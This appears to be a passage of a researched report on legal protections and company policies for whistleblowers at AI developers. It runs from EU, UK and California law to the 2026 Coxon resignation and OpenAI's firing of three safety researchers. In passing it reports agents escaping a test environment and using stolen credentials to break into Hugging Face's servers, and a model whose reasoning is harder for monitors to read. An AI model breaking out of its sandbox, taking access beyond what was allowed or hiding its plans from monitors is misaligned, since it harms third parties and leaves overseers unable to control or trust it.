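The Commission does not appear to have published any figures on the tool's use. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and nothing public suggests that a whistleblower prompted them. The office also has a separate complaints form open to everyone. Complaints made on that form are not anonymous, according to Latvijas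 Banka, Latvia's central bank, so an employee who used it by mistake would have to give her name.

### Halet and the leaked tax returns

A leaker who does not meet Article 15's conditions may still be able to rely on the right to free expression. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, hears claims against 46 countries, including France and the United Kingdom. In 2023 it ruled for a man who had given his employer's documents to a journalist.

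Raphaël Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PwC, which arranged favourable tax deals with the Luxembourg authorities for multinational companies. In 2012 he gave a French journalist 16 confidential documents, mostly clients' tax returns. Another PwC employee had already leaked a much larger set, and the scandal became known as LuxLeaks. PwC dismissed Halet, and a criminal court convicted him in 2016. An appeal court reduced his sentence to a €1,000 fine, and he had to pay PwC a symbolic €1 in damages. The judges accepted that the documents were genuine and of public interest, but thought that they revealed little new information and that the harm to PwC mattered more.

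Halet first lost at the European Court as well, in 2021. He then took the case to its Grand Chamber of 17 judges, which ruled in his favour by 12 votes to five in February 2023. The court applied six criteria that Yurttaguel (2024) traces to an earlier case, *Guja v. Moldova*:

1. **The channel used.** The tax deals were legal and part of PwC's normal business, so a complaint inside the firm would have been pointless. The court accepted that he could go directly to the press.
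2. **Authenticity.** The documents were genuine.
3. **Good faith.** Halet had not acted for money or to hurt his employer.
4. **The public interest.** The returns added to a debate about corporate tax that was already under way in Luxembourg and across Europe.
5. **The damage.** PwC's reputation suffered, at least for a while. Halet had also taken data, broken professional secrecy and harmed the interests of PwC's clients.
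6. **The penalty.** Dismissal combined with a criminal conviction would deter other whistleblowers, as ETUC's *Halet v Luxembourg (no. 21884/18)* notes.

According to the summary at the head of the European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the Luxembourg judges misapplied the fourth criterion by interpreting the public interest too narrowly, and the fifth by weighing only the harm to the employer. The Grand Chamber did its own weighing and found that the public interest outweighed all the harm, including the harm to clients.

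The judgment matters for AI because Halet exposed nothing illegal. The court held that the public can have an interest in conduct that is lawful but reprehensible, and even in matters where people disagree about whether there is harm, although the interest is strongest when someone has broken the law. Meta's chatbot rules would fit this reasoning well, because they were genuine and concerned children's safety.

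Counting on the same result would still be risky for a leaker. Courts weigh all six criteria together, and experienced judges disagreed about Halet's case at every stage. A leaked document that explained how to reproduce a dangerous capability would do far more damage than a tax return. Halet also waited more than ten years to win. The court awarded him €15,000 in damages plus his legal costs, but did not give him his job back.

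### Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act

The United Kingdom left the EU before the Directive's deadline and relies on an older law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which covers employees, agency workers and many contractors. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there.

To be protected, a British worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include crime and the breach of a legal obligation, but also danger to "the health or safety of any individual" and damage to the environment, so she can report a dangerous model even if it breaks no rule.

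The danger must already exist or be "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about legal obligations, an appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. A researcher who thinks a model has a 5% chance of helping someone start a pandemic therefore cannot claim that a pandemic is likely. She could argue that exposing people to a 5% risk itself endangers them, much as running a red light on an empty road does, but no tribunal appears to have decided this for AI.

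A whistleblower must also disclose information, not merely make an accusation. In 2009, an appeal tribunal explained that a hospital worker discloses information if she complains that the wards have gone uncleaned for two weeks and that someone left needles lying around, but not if she complains only that the hospital is ignoring health and safety rules. Later judges softened the distinction, but they still expect specific facts. An AI company employee would meet that standard by reporting that "the model passed on working malware in 14 of 20 tests", but not by saying only that "we are racing towards disaster".

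The conditions are stricter the further the recipient is from the company. A worker who reports to her employer or her lawyer needs only the beliefs described above. The Act also allows reports to "prescribed persons", who include Members of Parliament and regulators such as the Health and Safety Executive, which deals with dangers to the public from work activities. To report to one of them, she must also reasonably believe that her information is substantially true and that the matter falls within the recipient's remit.

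A worker who goes to the press must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, and must not be acting for personal gain, which would normally rule out selling her story. Going to the press must also be reasonable in all the circumstances, including how serious the problem is and how the company responded to any earlier warning. Finally, one of these must apply:

- She has already reported substantially the same information to her employer or a prescribed person.
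- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she reports to either of them.
- No prescribed person covers the matter, and she reasonably believes that the employer would hide or destroy the evidence.

These last three conditions do not apply if the problem is "exceptionally serious". A model that could help to kill thousands of people might qualify, but a tribunal would decide that only after she had spoken out.

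If her employer dismisses her for a protected disclosure, a tribunal can award compensation without the usual cap. She can also ask it to continue her contract until the full hearing, but she must apply within seven days of losing her job. Britain has no equivalent of the Directive's presumption of retaliation for dismissals. The disclosure must be the main reason for the dismissal, and a recently hired employee has to prove that it was. Like the Directive, the Act voids any part of a confidentiality agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure.

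### One researcher in Paris, another in London

Suppose an AI company's model gave expert help with a biological weapon in internal tests, and the company is about to release it in Europe. A researcher in the Paris office and another in London have the test report and believe that the safeguards are inadequate. Either could safely give the report to a manager.

The Paris researcher could also send it to the AI Office, with full protection, as evidence that the company is breaching the AI Act. Even if the Act did not apply, French law would protect her, because it goes further than the Directive and covers people who report a "threat" to the general interest in good faith and without payment. She could report such a threat to the Defender of Rights, an independent public authority that directs whistleblowers to the right body.

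The London researcher could report the same breach, because British law also covers breaches of foreign law. But the AI Office is not a prescribed person in Britain, so he would have to meet the same conditions as someone who goes to a newspaper. He could probably show more easily that it was reasonable to tell a regulator than a newspaper, but he would be safer writing to his MP or the Health and Safety Executive. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models and would understand the report best, does not appear to be a prescribed person either.

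Their positions are reversed if their managers ignore the warning and they consider calling a journalist. The London researcher has already told his employer, which meets one of the three alternative conditions, but he would still need to persuade a tribunal that going to the press was reasonable. The Paris researcher would normally have to report to an authority first and wait at least three months. If the launch is next week, she would have to rely on Article 15's exception for danger, and a test report showing that the model gives expert help with a biological weapon would be strong evidence for it.

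## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and what company policies let staff say

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and wrote seven posts on X about what he believed and what he had heard colleagues say. He released no documents, whereas the researchers in Paris and London each had a test report to hand over. By September 13, his first post had 169 million views.

Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said both were racing to build AI that could improve itself and far surpass people.

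### What Coxon alleged

Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He believed that researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making that decision alone. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), he thought the solution might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

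Nearly all of this was opinion or prediction. His most important factual claim appeared in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprinted. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear in private. He named none of them, and the posts that reporters quoted contained no test results or details of unreleased models, so readers could not check the claim unless other insiders confirmed it.

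### Colleagues who agreed in public

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Within a day, while still employed there, he replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

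Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution".

Hubinger's reply is good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, because he had a job to lose and no obvious reason to make his employer look reckless. It is much weaker evidence of the danger itself, since his 10% is a personal estimate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the industry, similarly accepted in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Coxon could testify to common thinking at the two companies, but considered some of Coxon's claims speculative and outside his expertise.

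Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to paddo. Then, on September 13, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with most of what Coxon had written. They still disagreed about the remedy. In an essay published the day before, Amodei had supported pacing AI development but wrote that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

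The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). When the safety researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar warning, his post reached about 6 million. paddo credits the difference to the colleagues who publicly agreed with Coxon. Their support probably helped, but the public was also more worried by then. Over the summer both companies had announced that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems.

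### Attacks on his experience and motives

Some critics thought Coxon had not been at Anthropic long enough to judge it. In a reply reprinted in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could reach "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job". Accounts of Coxon's time at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months. Bremmer didn't mention that Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI, which Marcus pointed out while complaining that people were spreading lies about Coxon's career. Coxon's short stay is a fair reason to discount what he said about Anthropic, but Hubinger, Marks and Benton knew the company better and agreed with him.

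Others questioned his motives. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon had feared an AI catastrophe long before he joined either company, and that a network of like-minded activists had planned the publicity. He allowed that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt. The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the first post. paddo considers this an ordinary press embargo, in which a reporter gets a story early and agrees not to publish it until a set time.

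On September 24, the media company Pirate Wires made a more specific allegation. Citing unnamed sources, it reported that a public relations firm representing prominent AI safety advocates had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any outside organisation. SmokingJoe (2026), a user of the forum Free Republic, reposted the allegation under the title *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

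Coxon said in his original posts that the fears he described were not a "marketing stunt". He later told Axios that he resigned two months before his equity would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). He does not seem to have publicly answered the Pirate Wires report. If the report is right, he misled people about how he arranged his publicity, which would give them reason to trust him less on claims that nobody else has confirmed.

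Coxon's critics have interests too. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups opposed to regulation have been amplifying attacks on former employees. He accepts that well-funded groups are also promoting warnings about AI.

### Testimony to the New York City Council

On October 5 Coxon testified at a New York City Council hearing on the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, were also on the witness list. Coxon said that AI companies "move fast, break things, fix them later", an approach he said might suit a photo-sharing app but not a technology this powerful. He thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control", according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Like his posts, his testimony gave his judgement rather than new evidence.

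Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta told the Council that they were focused on safety. Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, asked them to estimate the probability of the worst case. Hubinger, speaking for himself, had already volunteered a number, but OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know, and that a 1% chance would be as unacceptable as a 20% one. Menin called Dwyer's answer "flippant at best".

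Menin also encouraged current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially", as Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. The Council is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law.

### Why an opinion is legally safer than a document

A confidentiality agreement covers company information, so it would apply to an employee who sends a reporter an internal test report but not to one who only calls her employer reckless. Hubinger's 10% was his own estimate. His remark that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence came closer to disclosing company information because it described the state of the company's research, but it was so general that a competitor could hardly have used it. Coxon's account of private conversations also came closer, since a strict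 agreement might cover what executives say in meetings. But he gave no names or details, so Anthropic would have struggled to show what secret he had revealed.

A non-disparagement clause can forbid an opinion, although Anthropic had promised in 2024 not to enforce such clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

Defamation law also protects opinions more than factual claims. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion on a matter of public concern is protected unless it implies a fact that could be proved false. A court could establish whether a named manager had altered a safety score, but not whether a company is "gambling with our lives". Insiders need to be a little more careful than outsiders, because readers may assume that an insider's harsh opinion rests on undisclosed facts.

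An opinion also gives the authorities less to investigate. Senator Hawley could demand every version of Meta's chatbot rules because Reuters had shown that the rules existed and what they allowed. Coxon's posts identified no records that a regulator could request.

### Whether "whistleblower" is the right word

Chen called Coxon a whistleblower, as did many headlines. In everyday usage, the word fits an insider who gives up his job to warn the public. If a whistleblower must report to someone able to act, the word fits Coxon's testimony to the Council better than his posts, because the Council can pass city laws.

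Coxon would probably not have qualified for protection under the statutes that matter most for AI staff. His pretraining research would not normally have made him a covered employee under SB 53, which doesn't protect public posts anyway. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers testimony to a public inquiry, but only about violations of law, and Coxon accused the companies of irresponsibility rather than of breaking a particular rule. A British tribunal would have looked for specific facts in his claims and found few.

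All of this would matter far more to a colleague who posted the same seven messages and hoped to keep her job than it did to Coxon, who had already resigned.

### What the companies' written policies cover

Where no statute applies, such an employee depends on her employer's rules. OpenAI published a three-page policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. In December 2025, Anthropic published one of its policies, which covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of public commitments on testing and safeguards. The table draws on OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and, for Anthropic, on AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

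| | OpenAI (January 2026) | Anthropic (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and external evaluators |
| On what | Breaches of law or company policy, and any good-faith concern that its technology could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the RSP |
| To whom | A manager, HR, the legal team, the compliance team or a hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report is about that officer |
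| Anonymity | The hotline lets staff exchange messages with the compliance team without giving their names | Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside service |
| Protection | OpenAI may discipline or dismiss anyone who retaliates against a good-faith report | Anthropic treats internal reports of RSP breaches as legally protected from retaliation |

Anthropic handles other kinds of misconduct under policies it has not published. Its *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

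Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, confirmed that it had one. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), xAI said the policy was private because it "only applies to xAI employees". That is a poor reason, because OpenAI published its policy even though it applies only to people who work for OpenAI, and someone considering a job at xAI might well want to read the rules first.

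AIWI's comparison leaves out Microsoft. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company are all publicly traded, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires them to give employees a confidential and anonymous way to report accounting problems. The act does not require them to accept reports about dangerous models through that channel.

OpenAI's policy gives staff unusually broad freedom to report to the authorities. Anyone who works for the company may go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate for reports made in good faith. The authorities include regulators, law enforcement and "legislative authorities such as Congress". A current employee who accepted Menin's invitation could argue that a city council is also a legislative authority. OpenAI makes the same promise to contractors, whom SB 53 does not cover.

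How OpenAI handles an internal report depends on how the company classifies it. Suppose a tester believes her team skipped part of the testing required by the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. If she reports misconduct, an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a rule. If OpenAI treats her report as an "AI Safety Concern", the compliance team asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can then refer the matter to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that the right people have already decided. OpenAI says this second process is not a formal investigation.

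Her complaint could fit either category. OpenAI lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as a safety concern but treats intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct. She may not know whether her managers skipped the tests on purpose, which an investigation would determine.

### What current staff may say in public

OpenAI's policy counts "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct and forbids staff to take documents outside the company's computer systems "unless protected by law". It has no rule on personal opinions, so an employee who posts that AI companies should slow down does not violate it. But OpenAI has not promised to protect her, because its ban on retaliation covers only people who raise concerns internally or with an outside authority.

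An appendix for EU staff explains when the law may protect a disclosure to the media, but part of it could mislead them. According to the appendix, an employee may qualify if she has reported "internally and/or to a competent authority" and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. Under the Whistleblower Directive, she meets this condition only if she has reported to an authority. Some countries may offer broader protection, but an employee who told only her manager before calling a journalist might not be protected.

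In practice, what current staff say depends mostly on informal norms. Hubinger warned of catastrophe without revealing secrets, which fits the bargain Joshua Achiam described in 2024. Two members of OpenAI's safety staff did the same when they wrote, in a personal capacity, that the companies should slow down. Anthropic does not appear to have punished Hubinger, Marks or Benton.

Their experience is weak evidence of what would happen to an employee whose chief executive disagreed with her, because within days Amodei had publicly taken much the same view. A private employer in America can generally dismiss someone for a post it dislikes. California, however, bars employers from controlling their workers' political activities, and the state's highest court has interpreted that phrase to include promoting a cause. An employee who campaigned for a ban on training new models could make a good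 argument under that law, but one who only gave her estimate of the odds of extinction would have a weaker case.

### How outsiders assess the policies

AIWI began a campaign called Publish Your Policies in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories, including legal experts, academics and former employees of AI companies. They want developers to publish their whistleblowing policies so that outsiders can judge the policies and staff can understand them before needing to use them. By December 2025, two of the six companies that AIWI tracked had published at least one policy.

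AIWI calls publishing a whistleblowing policy "Level 1" transparency. A company reaches "Level 2" by also reporting how people use the system and what happens to those who do, such as how many reports it receives, how many are anonymous and how often retaliation follows. No AI company had reached Level 2. Anthropic had come closest, by promising internal and external reviews of its policy and by informally giving METR some figures during a review of its RSP.

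AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy against the EU Directive and best-practice principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, and made 13 recommendations. It found that OpenAI had at least partly followed eight of them in its 2026 policy, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI had given its compliance team the central role that its lawyers used to play, created the separate category for safety concerns, and set deadlines. The company now aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days.

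AIWI still found large gaps:

- OpenAI offers no appeal to someone who disagrees with the outcome.
- It promises to get consent before sharing a reporter's identity only in the appendix for EU staff.
- It does not commit in the policy to the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires for its internal channel.
- It has not made clear that its promise against retaliation is legally binding.

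AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of these things without writing them down. The last gap is probably the most serious, because American technology companies usually hire people at will and state in their contracts that company policies do not change this. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* similarly criticized the 2024 version for being too general about the protection staff would get.

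The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, rates companies on their policies and their records. One of its benchmarks is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives publishing a whistleblower policy as an example of a healthy risk culture. The institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) noted no publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation incidents at Anthropic since summer 2025. That is mildly reassuring at best, because OpenAI's exit agreements went unreported for five years.

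Companies can also use voluntary policies to argue against binding ones. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. However, Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 in September 2025.

### When the problem is the management

Employees have good reasons to report a concern inside the company first. Colleagues can tell quickly whether a worrying test result is a real danger or a broken test, and they can delay a launch when a regulator may not be able to act in time. OpenAI makes this argument when it calls safety concerns "high context". Internal reports also keep dangerous technical details away from the public. AIWI, which is wary of internal channels, accepts that good ones reduce misconduct and catch problems while they are small.

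Its figures on retaliation are less encouraging. In 2021, 75% of successful SEC cases came from people who had first reported internally, but so did 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. If both percentages described the same group of whistleblowers, those who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not. They describe different groups, so the true ratio could be quite different. An employer also cannot punish someone for a report it does not know about, and people who go straight to the SEC can often keep their report secret.

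Employees who report a problem inside the company first can also lose legal protection. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation, gives people who report securities violations to the SEC stronger remedies than Sarbanes-Oxley does, including double back pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that an employee who had reported only to his managers could not claim these remedies. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, also warns that company lawyers who receive a complaint must act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's.

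AIWI suggests that employees ask how likely it is that senior management is unaware of the problem. An internal report gives executives information they need and probably want if a team has hidden a failed test from them, but if they have already seen the result and decided to launch, they learn only that someone objects. Anthropic's published policy sends complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the president, which helps if the officer is at fault but much less if the president also approved the decision.

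Coxon objected to decisions that the leaders of both companies had made knowingly. His complaint would not have suited Anthropic's RSP channel, because he did not allege a breach of the RSP. An OpenAI employee with the same complaint could have sent it to the compliance team as a safety concern. The team would have asked whether the right people had made the decision with enough information, and could well have concluded that they had.

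## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, about three weeks after Coxon's posts, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff, over how they had handled company information, partly in private conversations with outside safety researchers. OpenAI says they broke clear rules, while the three say they were doing their jobs.

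### From the Hugging Face break-in to the dismissals

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI published its own account five days later. In an August letter to OpenAI, the office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, noted that the intrusion seemed to have happened several days before the company became aware of it. Casar later addressed the dismissals as well.

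OpenAI asked METR, an external evaluator founded by Beth Barnes, to investigate, and Korbak became METR's technical contact at the company. OpenAI also gave access to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. The two organisations had six days, and critics complained that METR got too little time and access (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). METR published a detailed report in late August.

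On September 1 The Information ran an article about Astra, OpenAI's newest model. Developers often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, because a model about to cheat on a task often writes out its plan. Astra reportedly used a design that improved its performance but made this reasoning less visible. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source. Its security team called Korbak, Balesni and Wang into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. The team then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

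During the same weeks, OpenAI publicly promised outsiders more access. On September 12, Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. On September 29, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments was for each company to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding," which suggests nobody could sue a company for ignoring it.

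OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days later. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for sharing it.

### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI gave one public explanation for all three dismissals, but the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describe quite different conduct. On October 8 they published an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and each also posted a short account on X.

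Korbak had been studying why models like Astra had become harder to monitor. He says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. The head of safety said the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." According to the joint letter, OpenAI was developing its rules for such an investigation as it went along, and Korbak made every effort to follow the rules in place at the time.

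Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, but his dispute with OpenAI seems to concern another project. He was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable, which required talking to people outside OpenAI. He says the company told him it had lost trust in him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". By his account, board members and senior executives knew about the work, he checked in with his managers throughout, and he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

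Wang, a programme manager, says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT did not. The executive's messages kept appearing among her own, and she clicked on a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. If her account is complete, her dismissal had nothing to do with evaluators or other outsiders.

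OpenAI reportedly believed that the three had passed details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, the security team checked their phones and found that their Signal chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

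The researchers deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak's denial is hard to take literally, because METR could hardly have investigated the break-in without seeing non-public information. He presumably means that he shared only what he was authorised to share. The researchers also deny being The Information's source, and say the article hurt their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Another rumour was about a memo written for the board. The researchers say OpenAI never raised the memo with them.

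### OpenAI's case

On October 9, OpenAI said of the three researchers that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

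A company that invites an evaluator in still has good reasons to control what the evaluator learns and how. Records of a break-in can reveal weaknesses in the company's defences that a hostile reader could exploit. An official channel also lets the company establish later what information staff shared, which it cannot do if they use private chats that delete themselves. Koch's complaint therefore proves less than it seems to, because OpenAI could keep its promise to share information with evaluators while forbidding employees to decide alone what to share.

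OpenAI also had reason to worry about espionage. A few weeks before the dismissals, police arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met. Many people who worry about advanced AI want companies to guard their models far more strictly, and those protections have to apply to safety researchers too.

OpenAI had tolerated a great deal of open dissent. By the three researchers' own count, 394 of its employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition on the speed of AI development. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes researchers who repeatedly clashed with their companies' strategies in public and sometimes got their way. If OpenAI had wanted to punish criticism, it could have dismissed more outspoken employees. This argument is somewhat weaker for Wang, who had coined the word "pacing" for what the petition asked for.

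### How the dismissals might affect other staff

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) says the three fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. They argue that the dismissals will damage this work even if OpenAI had a legitimate complaint. If a company fires people for conduct that seemed normal a month earlier, and does not explain what they did wrong, their colleagues can only protect their jobs by avoiding outsiders altogether. Wang wrote that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

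Nobody outside OpenAI can measure this effect. Unnamed sources still talked to Axios about OpenAI's internal debates in November, so the dismissals did not silence everyone. But if employees come to think that talking to an evaluator is as dangerous as talking to a reporter, some may choose the reporter, who can promise them anonymity, and OpenAI would then have less control over its information than before.

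In the letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promises to outside auditors, stop building models that are harder to monitor, and set out clearly how staff may work with external organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back. Clear rules on external work would take OpenAI little effort to write, and would also make it easier to dismiss people who break them.

### Evidence that neither side has published

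Several records could settle much of the dispute:

- the rules on talking to METR that applied in July and August, and any later changes to them
- whatever Korbak sent to METR, and whatever Balesni sent to other companies and safety groups
- Wang's requests to the IT department, and the log showing which emails she opened and when
- the surviving Signal messages
- OpenAI's own report of its investigation

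OpenAI may have good reason not to publish the details of the dismissals. Employers seldom do, because the former employee might sue for defamation or invasion of privacy. But that risk would not have stopped the company from giving Korbak a written explanation.

The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side. Someone hiding a leak would turn the feature on, but so would many security-minded people with nothing to hide. If the researchers shared nothing secret, the deleted messages might have helped prove it. METR does not appear to have commented on the dismissals, although it is well placed to know whether Korbak told it more than it had asked for.

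The phone checks may fall under section 980 of the California Labor Code, which generally forbids employers to ask staff to show them personal accounts and defines these broadly enough to include text messages. An employer may still ask for material it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. A search for the source of a leak seems to fit that exception, but OpenAI would have needed some reason to think these particular people's chats were relevant.

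In an October 29 letter, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why the company considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and urged Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They gave the company until November 13 to answer 11 sets of questions. Forcing a company to answer such a letter requires a committee subpoena.

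California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena around the time of the dismissals, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The Federal Trade Commission also opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither investigation was reported to concern the dismissals, but the three researchers could be useful witnesses in both. Federal law would protect them from trade secret claims if they reported a suspected violation of the law to officials in confidence.

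### Applying SB 53

SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, was in force throughout these events. A researcher who sued under it would have to meet several requirements.

Korbak's and Balesni's jobs probably qualified under SB 53. Both studied how well people can monitor models, and the law's list of critical safety incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Her job would probably qualify too if those cases dealt with risks on the scale that SB 53 covers.

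The researcher must also have had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had broken its duties under SB 53, or that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. In their letter, the three wrote that models were becoming harder to monitor and that something "truly catastrophic" could result. A court would probably find that too general. It would want something closer to a memo that identified a model, the test in which it had hidden its plans, and how this could lead to harm above the law's thresholds for a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in is not known to have come near those thresholds, although an employee could reasonably argue that the next one might. Korbak may well have written such a memo while studying Astra, but none is public. The three have not publicly accused OpenAI of violating its safety framework or making false statements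 about catastrophic risk.

The researchers have a harder problem with who received their reports, because SB 53 protects reports only to public authorities and certain people inside the company, which rules out METR, Redwood and Greenblatt. A claim would therefore have to rest on what the researchers told people inside OpenAI. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members and senior executives, some of whom would qualify as recipients, but that is not the same as reporting a danger to them.

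Two OpenAI employees may have come closer to making a protected report. According to the House Democrats, who cited The New York Times, the two warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The employees had described a specific failure to people who could correct it. On October 29, OpenAI reported that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Constantin does not identify the two employees, so it is unclear from her account whether either was one of the three dismissed researchers.

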